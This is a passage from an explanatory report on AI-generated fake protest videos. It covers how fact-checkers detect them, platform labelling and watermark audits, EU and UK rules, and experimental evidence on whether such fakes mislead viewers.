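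Several fakes use a high viewpoint. The Birmingham clip looks as if it was filmed from the air, the pro-Palestine reel shows the march from a tall building, and the November video shows people watching the march from above. A high shot makes a crowd look endless and hides errors in the faces. It is unknown whether the makers choose it for that reason. It may just be what a video model produces when asked for a huge march.

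Many of the fakes also closely follow real events. The Unite the Kingdom picture and the "No Kings" clip each appeared on the day of the real protest. People were already looking for pictures of those events, and a news search would have confirmed that a protest was taking place. A viewer who checked only that could easily have become more confident in the fake.

All of these patterns have exceptions. The Birmingham caption claimed a crowd of only 500, which would fit on a tennis court at two people per square metre. Such a modest number may have made the clip more believable.

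The 2025 fakes also used clips of similar length. According to Briceño, Google's Veo could make clips of up to eight seconds, which matched the "No Kings" video. The Israeli clip that Tariq examined was eight seconds long, and the two clips in the Japanese video were each slightly shorter. But a short clip is weak evidence of a fake, since people also post short clips of real marches. A maker can also get around the limit by joining clips.

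### Who makes them and why

Fact-checkers have traced a few of these fakes to the accounts that first posted them, though those accounts may not belong to the people who made them. Briceño traced the "No Kings" clip to a TikTok account that described itself as "covering the news you need to see". The next day, the account posted an almost identical video that was supposed to show Washington, D.C. In June it had posted an AI-generated crowd in Philadelphia.

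Tariq investigated a post with two clips of a supposed pro-Palestine protest in Japan, quite possibly the same two that Full Fact checked. A reverse image search led to a TikTok user who regularly posted AI-generated videos. Neither article identifies the person behind the account.

The most direct evidence about money comes from J Rosenbaum, an AI expert at RMIT University in Australia, who told Tariq that the videos were monetised, meaning that whoever posts them can earn money from the attention they get. Rosenbaum said that creators follow trends and that protests were big news at the time, so the videos were "hoping to cash in on that". This account is plausible, but Tariq's article contains no earnings or payment records for any of the clips.

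The captions fit this explanation. The caption on the Manchester video, "Do you stand with this massive crowd?", invites comments from people on either side but gives no information about the protest. Near-identical videos for different cities also make sense as a business, because once a format works, another version costs very little to make.

Political conviction could explain much of the same evidence. All three of the fakes that Briceño linked to the TikTok account showed protests against Trump, so its owner may have supported the cause, wanted the views, or both. TJ Thomson, a visual communication expert at RMIT, told Tariq that possible motives included mobilising support and attracting engagement. Footage of a large turnout can make a movement look popular, which gives its supporters a reason to share it.

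Thomson and Rosenbaum also raised a more hostile possibility, that someone could spread fake protest videos to make people doubt the real ones. None of the checks described here found evidence that a video's maker had this aim, and it would be hard to prove without private messages or a confession.

The people who share a fake may have different motives from the person who made it. The X user who posted the "No Kings" clip called the protest "amazing" and seems to have believed in it. Full Fact's account of the Unite the Kingdom picture gives no reason to think that Musk knew it was fake. Someone who makes fakes only for money can rely on sincere supporters to do most of the sharing.

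There is no public evidence of why the pro-Palestine reel was made. The best place to look would be the account's other posts. If it had also posted videos of huge marches under England flags, the motive would most likely be money, whereas a long history of posts about Gaza would suggest belief in the cause.

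## Labels on AI video: what platforms and laws require

Hutchinson found a SynthID watermark in the march reel after it was on Facebook, so the watermark had survived the upload. In principle, Facebook could have checked for it and shown every viewer a notice. But Full Fact still saw a need to publish an article explaining that the video was AI-generated.

Full Fact did not record in its verdict whether the Facebook post had an AI label, before or after the check. The post may have had one that viewers overlooked or could see only by opening a menu.

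### From a marked file to a visible notice

An AI label is a notice telling viewers that someone used AI to make or alter content. Either the poster or the platform can add it. A platform can add it automatically only if the generator marks the file, the mark survives editing and uploading, and the platform checks for that kind of mark. The notice then has to appear where people will see it. If any of these steps fails, the video looks ordinary to viewers.

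Content Credentials, a different kind of mark from SynthID, are signed metadata attached to a file. They can include who made the file, when, and with what tools. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Google, Meta, Adobe and the BBC. Software can use the signature to check whether anyone has changed the record since the tool or camera signed it.

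Content Credentials can hold much more information than a watermark. For example, they could record that someone opened a real photograph and used AI only to brighten a billboard, which SynthID cannot show. They can also help show that a recording is genuine. According to heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?*, some cameras already attach them to photographs, and the latest Google and Samsung phones are meant to do the same.

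Anyone can delete metadata without changing the picture, and YouTube does so by default. A missing record is therefore poor evidence that a march video is fake. Some companies combine metadata with a watermark containing an identifier, which software can use to look up and restore a deleted record.

Meta AI marks its pictures with simpler, unsigned metadata, using a standard field from the IPTC, a technical standards body for the news industry. In March 2026 Instagram recognised some of these pictures as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. A correctly marked file can therefore go unlabelled if the platform checks for a different kind of marking.

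In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested whether these marks survive on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They uploaded AI-generated files and downloaded them again where they could. Most of the metadata was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's checkers could still identify their own companies' content. They did not test Facebook, but the result there may well be similar.

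Someone might make a fake video of a march with a Google tool and post it on Instagram, where another person downloads it and then reposts it on Facebook. Its Content Credentials would probably be gone by then, so Facebook would have to look for Google's SynthID watermark. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists Facebook among nine platforms that look for signatures attached when content is made, such as Content Credentials and watermarks in metadata. Meta refers to "industry-standard" signals but does not say whether SynthID is one of them.

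### Meta's labels

Meta adds its basic label, "AI info", when its systems detect a signal that AI created the content or when the poster discloses this. Posters may have to disclose photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, but not images. One of Meta's examples is a realistic video of people walking around an outdoor market, so a realistic video of people marching down a street should need a label too. But a poster who found the video elsewhere and believes it is real has no reason to disclose anything.

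When the signal shows that AI only modified the content, Meta puts the notice in the post's options menu instead of on the post itself. Very few viewers are likely to look for it there. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), Facebook displayed "AI info" labels more than 380 billion times over 29 days in October 2024. Users clicked on them or otherwise interacted with them about 26 million times, or about once for every 15,000 displays.

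Two stronger labels, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI", are for realistic content that is especially likely to deceive the public about something important. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can add them. None of the three labels automatically reduces how many people see a post, though a pop-up may warn users who try to reshare it.

The penalties for failing to disclose are vague. Meta told the Oversight Board, which it set up to review its moderation decisions, that it penalises only repeated failures that staff have escalated. It may then limit the distribution of the user's posts or temporarily suspend some account features.

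### Fact-checkers' ratings

A fact-checker's rating can do more than an AI label to limit a fake's reach. Outside the United States, if a fact-checker rates a post False, Altered or Partly False, Meta may show it to fewer people, stop recommending it and reject it as an advertisement. The system was operating in the UK in May 2026, when Full Fact rated the supposed Unite the Kingdom picture false.

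The Oversight Board's November 2025 decision, *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*, explains that fact-checkers cannot rate a post just for being fake if it already has one of Meta's AI labels. They can still rate a separate false claim, such as a caption that says the crowd was at a real march.

This rule sensibly rewards people who disclose their use of AI, but it also means that an "AI info" label can protect a misleading video from a rating that would have reduced its reach, even if hardly anyone notices the label. A fact-checker would have little else to rate in the September reel, because its caption is vague.

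Full Fact rated the cost-of-living video "altered" because AI had created the footage. If Full Fact followed the rule, that post had no Meta AI label at the time, despite its watermark. The same cannot be inferred about the march reel, because it may never have had a formal rating.

Ratings may not remain available in the UK for long. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that Meta had renewed many of its fact-checking contracts outside the United States until the end of 2026, often for significantly less money. Meta also plans to extend Community Notes, in which users write the corrections, to the rest of the world. Meta's Oversight Board considers Community Notes inadequate on their own, a view that Full Fact welcomed in *Meta Oversight Board thinks Community Notes are inadequate as a standalone solution*. Full Fact has relevant experience, but it also earns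 money from the programme that Community Notes would replace.

### A Serbian protest and a fake missile strike

The Oversight Board's November 2025 decision concerned real footage of a protest in Serbia. After the arrest of the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025, someone added to it chants of "Duterte!", a patriotic Filipino song and the word "Netherland". The result looked like a rally for him in the Netherlands, where he faced charges at the International Criminal Court. The original post received about 100,000 views.

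Fact-checkers had already rated several similar videos false. Meta's software copies a rating only to identical or nearly identical posts, and the added song prevented a match. The Oversight Board thought this difference was too minor to matter. But it recognised that ignoring the soundtrack altogether could put a "false" label on a video that used the same pictures to debunk the claim.

People who make fake marches could avoid a rating in the same way, by reposting the crowd footage with different chants. Fact-checkers would then have to find and rate the new version. Meta refers suspicious posts to them, but a referral expires after seven days if nobody picks it up.

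The Board agreed with Meta that the post should stay up, but decided that it should have had a "High-Risk" label. Meta objected that nobody had escalated the post to its policy teams and that two months remained before the Philippine elections to correct the claim. The Board replied that the arrest of a former head of state was a critical event in its own right. It also found no basis for Meta's criteria in the public rules. An undated march somewhere in the UK would probably not count as a critical event, even on the Board's broader view.

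The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, from March 2026, concerns a wholly AI-generated clip. In June 2025 a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted a video of ruined buildings, supposedly live from Haifa in Israel. The video received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it nine times in total, but neither Meta nor a fact-checker reviewed it. The Board overturned Meta's decision to leave the video up without a "High Risk AI" label.

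At the time of that case, Meta could automatically add "AI info" labels only to still images. A video got one only if the poster disclosed the use of AI or Meta's staff intervened. The Board called this inadequate and recommended better detection tools and Content Credentials that users could see.

That limit no longer applied to Instagram by September 2026, when Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the platform automatically labelled most of their test videos. There is no equivalent test for Facebook, but Meta owns both platforms, so the old limit is weak evidence that Facebook could not label the march reel.

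### How often platforms label test uploads

In three audits between October 2025 and September 2026, auditors posted AI-generated content and checked whether a label appeared. None of the audits included Facebook.

| Audit | Test | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube | 169 posts (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on the same five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
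| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files from ten AI tools, in 59 uploads to four platforms | 36 uploads (61%): Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

In its first audit, Indicator found that Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools. In its second, it found that labeling depended on the platform, how Indicator made the file, and which device it used for the upload.

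Instagram's labelling has probably improved a lot, although its rates of 14% and 82% are not directly comparable because the two audits used different files. Indicator used only tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The later test included five files from those companies' tools, and Instagram labelled all five. If its rate had still been 15 in 105 and each upload were independent, the chance of this would be about 1 in 17,000. The uploads were not really independent, since a device or method that worked for one file would probably work for others.

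The September test is the most relevant to the march reel because Rijsbosch and colleagues carried it out eight days before Full Fact published its check. The platforms labelled 20 of 32 video uploads. All four labelled the video from Google's Gemini, which had Content Credentials and other metadata as well as SynthID, but only TikTok labelled the one from Kling. The sample was small, with at most one video and one image from each tool, and every prompt asked for a person walking down a street.

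Viewers may not see an AI label even when a video has one. Instagram and YouTube put some of these labels only in the post description, which takes one or two clicks to open.

The researchers also collected 10,722 of other people's posts from searches on subjects such as war, floods, Donald Trump and AI itself, and examined 500 by hand. Only 33% of the realistic fakes they identified in politically or socially sensitive contexts had an AI label applied by the platform. These fakes had a median of 160,000 views.

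The 33% rate is probably lower than the 61% partly because the test files came straight from the AI tools with their marks intact. People who post fakes may have edited them, copied them from another platform or used a tool that adds no mark. The collection could also include posts from as far back as August 2023, before Meta introduced its current labels. For an old copy of a fake march, 33% is probably the better guide, though it relies on human judgements that may be wrong.

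### What EU law requires

Under Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, a company that provides a generative AI system must put machine-readable marks in its output. Under Article 50(4), anyone who uses such a system to make a deepfake must visibly disclose that it is artificial.

Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. A company that fails to comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its annual revenue, according to heise online.

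The legal definition of a deepfake covers realistic fakes of places and events as well as people. A realistic video of an invented march would normally qualify, although the definition refers to "existing" events, because the European Commission's guidelines of July 2026 include content that resembles something that could plausibly exist. The definition applies whether or not the maker intended to deceive.

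The Act's duty to disclose has a large exemption for people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. A supporter who generates a video of a march at home and posts it from a personal account is probably exempt, but a business that makes such videos for advertising income probably isn't. Article 50(4) applies only to the person who used the AI system, so it doesn't cover someone who reposts the video.

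A different law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms, including Facebook, to assess and reduce serious risks from their services, such as harm to elections and public debate. Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure, but does not require platforms to label every fake. The Commission's election guidelines recommend such labels and recommend keeping them when users reshare a post. Platforms must also enforce their own terms, including any rule that requires users to disclose AI use.

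On 24 July 2026 Massin announced that Google was signing the EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which sets out ways to meet the Article 50 duties. She also warned that too many overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse people. Google has an interest in lighter regulation, but the concern is reasonable because Meta alone has three AI labels and a separate set of fact-checking ratings.

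### What UK law requires

The UK has no general equivalent of Article 50. Full Fact's *A system under strain* (June 2026) recommended compulsory labels. It also called for the Representation of the People Bill to include rules on deepfakes, and for EU-style duties to manage serious risks. These are proposals from a campaigning charity.

In the charity's YouGov poll from March, 66% of UK adults thought the government was doing too little about AI-generated misinformation, and 9% thought it was doing the right amount. Respondents were not asked to choose between particular rules, so the result is weak evidence of support for compulsory labels.

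Some UK laws apply to false posts whether or not AI made them. The Online Safety Act 2023 makes it an offence to send, without a reasonable excuse, a message that the sender knows is false and intends to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm. Someone who posted the march reel to show support for Palestinians would be very unlikely to meet that test. Election law also generally requires digital campaign material to name whoever promoted it, but knowing the promoter's name does not help voters judge whether a crowd is real.

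| Who | EU law | UK law | Meta's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker | Must add machine-readable marks | No general duty to mark output | None for outside toolmakers |
| Platform | The largest must reduce serious risks, and labels are one listed measure | No general duty to label AI content | Meta adds labels when it detects certain signals or its staff intervene |
| Poster | Must disclose a deepfake they made with AI, unless the use was purely personal | No general duty to disclose AI | May have to label realistic AI video and audio |

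UK viewers can still benefit from the EU's rules, because a company that has to mark its output for European customers has little reason to build an unmarked version for the UK. But Google did not need the law to start marking videos. The Birmingham clip contained SynthID in April 2026, before the EU duty began.

### The Glasgow candidate's "illustrative" clips

An accurate disclaimer can still fail to inform many of a video's viewers. During the Scottish election campaign in April 2026, Arzoo Waqqar Abdullah, an independent candidate in Glasgow Southside, shared AI-generated videos of himself meeting voters, speaking at rallies and visiting a school and a hospital. None of these events had happened. Full Fact found SynthID watermarks in the clips, along with shops with gibberish signs and buses that blended into each other.

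Each post described its video as an "illustrative AI scene", but only at the end of the caption, which viewers often had to click "see more" to read. After Full Fact contacted Abdullah, he removed the posts and uploaded the videos again with the disclaimer at the top. He said the videos were always meant to represent his goals, not past events.

Moving the disclaimer was a clear improvement, but the wording was still ambiguous. An "illustrative" scene could be a reconstruction of a real visit, so a voter could reasonably have assumed the candidate had spoken at a similar rally. "This event did not happen" would have prevented that mistake. A caption can also get lost when someone downloads a video and reposts it. Text across the picture would be harder to lose, though someone could still crop it out.

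The Electoral Commission, which regulates UK election campaigns, told Full Fact that it expects campaigners to label AI-generated material clearly and not to mislead voters. At the time it was piloting a system to detect deepfakes that falsely depict candidates or aim to mislead voters about the electoral process. Full Fact had sent the Commission the original posts, with the disclaimer at the end, but the Commission said the videos were outside the pilot because they were labelled.

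That may be a sensible way for a small pilot to focus on undisclosed fakes, but it is a poor test of whether a label is adequate. In their audit, Rijsbosch and colleagues did not count AI disclosures in captions as labels, partly because people do not always see them while scrolling. By that standard, the Glasgow clips would still have been unlabelled after Abdullah moved the disclaimer, unless the platform had added its own label.

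## Whether such videos mislead people and do harm

Labels and fact checks matter only if fakes affect the people who see them. A fake march could do so in four ways:

- Viewers may believe that the clip is real.
- They may misjudge how much support a cause has.
- They may change their own views or conduct, for example by joining a march or sharing the clip.
- They may become more likely to doubt genuine footage.

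Nobody has shown any of these effects for the September reel. It probably fooled someone, but Hutchinson judged only how the clip was made and didn't assess what viewers thought of it.

One effect can occur without the others. A supporter of the Palestinian cause could believe the crowd was real without changing their opinions. Someone else could recognise the clip as a fake and still come away with a vague impression that the marches are enormous.

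### Full Fact's figures on harm

Six days after Full Fact published its check of the march video, its training manager, Joseph O'Leary, asked in a comment piece titled *What's the harm?* how many of the AI fakes the charity checks cause harm. These fakes make up nearly a quarter of its checks.

O'Leary's piece draws on Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study with the University of Westminster. The researchers examined 112 examples of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation, including videos, audio, images and false statements from chatbots. People across the UK had seen these tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers sorted the examples in two separate ways:

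| Question | Result | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| How misleading was it? | Substantively false or misleading | 94 | 83.9% |
| | Only narrowly inaccurate | 18 | 16.1% |
| Could it have specific consequences? | Substantive potential | 46 | 41.1% |
| | No or very limited potential | 66 | 58.9% |

So at least 48 of the 94 substantively misleading examples had little or no potential for specific consequences.

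The possible consequences fall into eight fields, including social unrest, abuse, financial scams and damage to health. A fake march would fit best under the eighth, changes in social and political attitudes that influence events. The researchers counted harm from repeated exposure to similar claims as well as from a single item, so a clip that does no harm by itself could still count as contributing to harm if it is one of many videos of fake marches.

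The 41.1% is a judgement about potential harm, not a finding that 46 fakes caused harm. The study's harm-risk model cannot replace evidence about what viewers thought or did afterwards. Full Fact describes the 112 examples as a snapshot, not an exhaustive sample, so the percentage may not hold for AI fakes in general. The reel appeared too late to be included in the study.

### Why a caseload does not measure how common fakes are

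"Nearly a quarter" is a share of what Full Fact checks, not of what people see online. Suppose 500 of 10,000 false posts, or 5%, are AI-generated. If fact-checkers examine 6% of the AI-generated posts and 1% of the others, they will check 30 AI fakes and 95 other posts. AI fakes will then make up 24% of their checks, although they are 5% of the false posts and a much smaller share of all posts.

Fact-checkers have reason to choose AI fakes over other claims, because a watermark can let them reach a verdict quickly, while a misleading claim about hospital waiting lists may take days to check. Fact-checks can also underrepresent AI fakes, because a fake that nobody suspects never reaches a fact-checker.

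Growth in Full Fact's caseload is hard to interpret for the same reason. According to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026), Full Fact suspected AI involvement in four of its published checks in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025. AI fakes surely became more common, but detection tools also improved during that time, so the increase doesn't show that the number of fakes online rose nearly sevenfold.

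### What the comments on the halal march prove

The best evidence that a fake march has fooled people comes from the video of Muslims supposedly demanding halal standards. Its caption began "BREAKING: Massive Crowds Shut Down London", and the crowd appeared to chant "Access to halal for all." Full Fact found hundreds of comments from people who believed the video was real, but no evidence of such a march in London or elsewhere in the country.

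Hundreds of such comments are good evidence that some people believed the video. A few may have come from automated accounts or people who were joking, but it is hard to believe that all of them did.

Comments can't show what share of viewers believed the video. If 500 people wrote comments that showed they believed it, they would be 5% of an audience of 10,000 but only 0.05% of an audience of a million. Other viewers may have believed it without commenting, or seen through it and scrolled on. The same problem applies to AI-generated clips of Muslim women complaining about life in Australia. AAP FactCheck's *AI glitches expose fake videos of Muslims complaining about Australia* notes that one clip had more than a million views and that the comments suggest many viewers believed the footage. That is probably right, but "many" could mean a thousand people or half a million.

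The comments are even weaker evidence that the halal video changed anyone's mind. Full Fact believes the video is part of a trend of "ragebait", content designed to provoke anger to attract engagement. Angry commenters may have been just as hostile to Muslims before they saw it. To measure a change, researchers would need to know what viewers thought beforehand, or compare them with similar people who never saw the video.

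People's prior views may also affect whether they are fooled. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) cites research in which people were less likely to spot a deepfake when they agreed with its content. If that holds for videos of crowds, a fake march would be most convincing to people who already support its cause or fear it.

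### Overconfidence and sharing

Xue and colleagues tested how well US adults recognise AI video and also asked how likely they were to share each clip with family or friends. The average answer was only 2.44 on a seven-point scale.

Participants who were overconfident, meaning more certain of their judgements than their accuracy justified, were more willing to share clips. Other things being equal, someone about 20 percentage points more overconfident than average scored about a third of a point higher on the sharing scale. More overconfident participants were more willing to share clips they thought were real, but less willing to share clips they thought were AI-generated.

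A viewer who is confident that a fake march is real might therefore share it. But the researchers measured judgement, certainty and willingness to share at the same time, so they can't show that overconfidence causes sharing. The clips also showed everyday scenes about health, the environment and entertainment, and people may share a video of a political march for different reasons, such as to show which side they are on.

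Knowing more about AI gives only partial protection. Participants who rated their own AI literacy highly did better than others but also overestimated themselves more. Older participants did worse but were not correspondingly less confident.

*Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) found that visible flaws in deepfake videos made their messages less credible to viewers. If generators keep producing fewer flaws, viewers will lose some of that protection against being misled.

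### Misjudging how much support a cause has

A crowd video gives viewers a reason to think that many people support a cause. This effect distinguishes a fake march from fake videos that don't show crowds, but it has the least evidence. None of the experiments in this section measured it.

A suitable experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show the reel to half of a sample of UK adults and footage of an ordinary street to the rest, then ask both groups how many people attended the last national march and what share of the public supports it. They could repeat the test with a fake video of a march under England flags. In each test, the difference between the two groups' answers would show how far the fake had shifted people's estimates.

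The reel's effect on viewers is hard to predict. They might greatly overestimate the turnout at a march but barely change their estimate of public support, since even a quarter of a million marchers would be less than half a percent of the UK population. The same change in beliefs could also affect people's conduct in opposite ways, because supporters may feel encouraged to join a movement that looks popular, while opponents may feel threatened by it.

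### Influence after a warning

Experiments on deepfake warnings provide better evidence that fakes can affect judgements, although they tested accusations against individuals, not crowds. Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, Americans watched a secretly filmed video in which a fictional local official admitted taking a bribe. In the third, people in the UK watched a fictional vegan influencer admit to having been seen eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video they were about to watch had been flagged as a deepfake.

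The table gives the percentage of participants in the second and third experiments who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | Warning | Bribe video | Vegan video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | None | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Fake | Deepfakes exist | 62.5% | Not tested |
| Fake | This video is a deepfake | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real | None | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real | Deepfakes exist | 82.1% | Not tested |
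| Real | This video is a deepfake | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Confession hidden by noise | None | 10.4% | Not tested |

The specific warning helped a lot, but about half of the people who received it still relied on the fake. Some may not have believed the warning, but in the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who received it and accepted that the video was a deepfake still used its content to conclude that the official was guilty.

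The groups were small. The 47.1% is 16 of 34 people, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 30% to 64%. A more serious objection is that the scenario was fictional. Some participants may have judged the official guilty in the way a film audience judges a character guilty, even though the audience knows an actor is playing the part. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out such explanations.

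*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) had large samples but still relied on a fictional event. In its two experiments, each with 1,250 UK participants, everyone read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. A warning lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but the ratings stayed higher than those given by people who had only read about the crash.

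In the first experiment, the warning accounted for about 13% of the variation in guilt ratings that the witness's accent did not explain. In the second, it accounted for 6%. Some versions of the second video introduced the witness as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. This introduction and a warning together removed only about half of the video's effect.

Some of the remaining influence may have been reasonable, because the warning described the content only as "likely to be false" and the accusation could still have been true. Spearing and colleagues also suggest that rejecting the accusation left participants without a culprit, so they kept using the only explanation they had. People who learn that a march was fake don't need a replacement explanation, because a day without a march needs none. A fake crowd could therefore have a weaker lasting influence than a fake accusation.

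However, participants saw these warnings before the video and could hardly miss them. Spearing and colleagues displayed theirs for at least five seconds. A Facebook user might see a small label or none, and a fact check is published after many people have watched the clip.

Later corrections can still work. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with chatbots that argued for or against conspiracy theories. The chatbots could raise belief as well as lower it, but subsequent corrections reversed the false beliefs they had promoted. The experiments tested conversations rather than videos, and every participant received the correction, whereas most people who scroll past a fake march will never read Full Fact's article about it.

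### What labels do to belief in other posts

Labelling a fake can change how people judge both the fake and the posts around it. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* with 1,354 people from the United States and the EU. Participants judged whether news posts were true. Both true and false claims appeared with AI-generated images and with human-made ones. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

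Labels helped participants reject false claims illustrated with AI-generated images. They correctly rejected 84.9% of these claims when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But participants in the groups with labels were also less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI-generated images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. Overall, they were very slightly worse at distinguishing true claims from false ones.

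This seems to be because people took "AI-generated" to mean "false" and the absence of a label as a sign of truth. That is a bad rule for march videos, since miscaptioned footage of a real crowd has no AI label and an honest campaign video with an AI-generated illustration may have one.

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites research by Pawelczyk and colleagues that found a similar spillover, in which labels made nearby unlabelled content seem more authentic. Platforms leave many fakes unlabelled, and viewers may trust them more because other posts have labels. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which AI labels reduced engagement, which gives people who post for clicks a reason not to disclose AI use.

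The side effects of labels have limits. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) again found that a label made content seem less accurate, but the label did not make people more distrustful in general or affect their support for the policy in the test, a universal basic income. Three-quarters of the participants who saw labels in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues wanted them on real platforms. The results support explaining labels more than they support abandoning them.

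### Real crowds dismissed as AI

In August 2024 Donald Trump, then running for president, claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd that met her plane at Detroit's airport. But thousands of people had attended, and news photographers and broadcasters had recorded them from several angles. Searching for other footage, which often exposes a fake march, also confirmed that this crowd was real.

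Clark and Lewandowsky use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage people gain by dismissing inconvenient real footage as fake. A politician doesn't need to prove that a rival's crowd is AI-generated if enough supporters are willing to doubt that it's real. But Trump's claim alone isn't evidence of how many people believed it, and people who doubt real images aren't always acting in bad faith. The social media users who questioned the Scottish National Party's picture of a real gathering had noticed distortions in it.

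Falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake can reduce the share of viewers who rely on it. When Clark and Lewandowsky told viewers that the genuine bribe video was a deepfake, that share fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. In the vegan experiment it fell only from 83.3% to 78.9%, and the difference in average ratings could have been due to chance.

A general warning that deepfakes exist also made viewers of the genuine bribe video less sure of the official's guilt. On a scale from −3 to +3, their average rating fell from 2.18 to 1.49, although they were no more likely to think the video was fake. For this reason, Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings. News about fake marches could have a similar effect if it leaves people thinking that no crowd video can be trusted. A fact check that gives the evidence against one named clip is less likely to do so.

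### How serious the harm is

Such videos may do harm even if some viewers aren't fooled. People in the UK saw the 112 fakes in the Westminster study tens of millions of times, and the warning experiments show that exposing a fake may not cancel its influence. LSE's *Seeing is believing* (2025) argues that visual misinformation is powerful because of the political narratives it feeds, so fact-checking individual pictures can't solve the problem. A viewer who already thinks the media hide huge protests may take a fake march as another example, and still hold that grievance long after forgetting the video.

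A deepfake can do more harm just before an election. According to Newswav's *UK democracy under 'immense strain'*, three days before Ireland's presidential election a deepfake falsely claimed that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. A voter who believed it might have stayed at home, and a correction after the election would have come too late. Connolly still won, so the deepfake didn't prevent her victory, but it may have changed some votes.

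The best evidence that people overstate the harm is how much misinformation is made without AI. Full Fact's 2026 report found that misleading use of genuine information is more common than fabrication, according to Gulf Today. Press Gazette's *Politicians' claims rather than AI fakes have kept UK election fact-checkers busy* reported that the charity's editor, Steve Nowottny, saw "relatively few signs" of deepfakes gaining traction during the 2024 general election, but that was before generators could make convincing crowds with sound. The 2026 finding still applies, since removing every AI-generated march from Facebook would leave the exaggerated attendance figures and the miscaptioned footage.

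Polls about trust do not settle the argument. Gulf Today reported that 48% of the public said political misinformation had affected their trust in institutions. Newswav reported the figure from the same poll as 48% of the 80% who were concerned about misinformation, which would be about 38% of adults. Either way, the question covered all kinds of political misinformation, and people cannot reliably judge what has changed their minds.

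The evidence justifies more concern about some fakes than others. It is easy to see how a fake could do harm if it accuses a named person, gives voters wrong information just before an election, or stirs up anger against a minority. A fake video of an undated march that flatters the movement's own supporters could do harm less directly, whatever the cause, and is most likely to make viewers overestimate the turnout.
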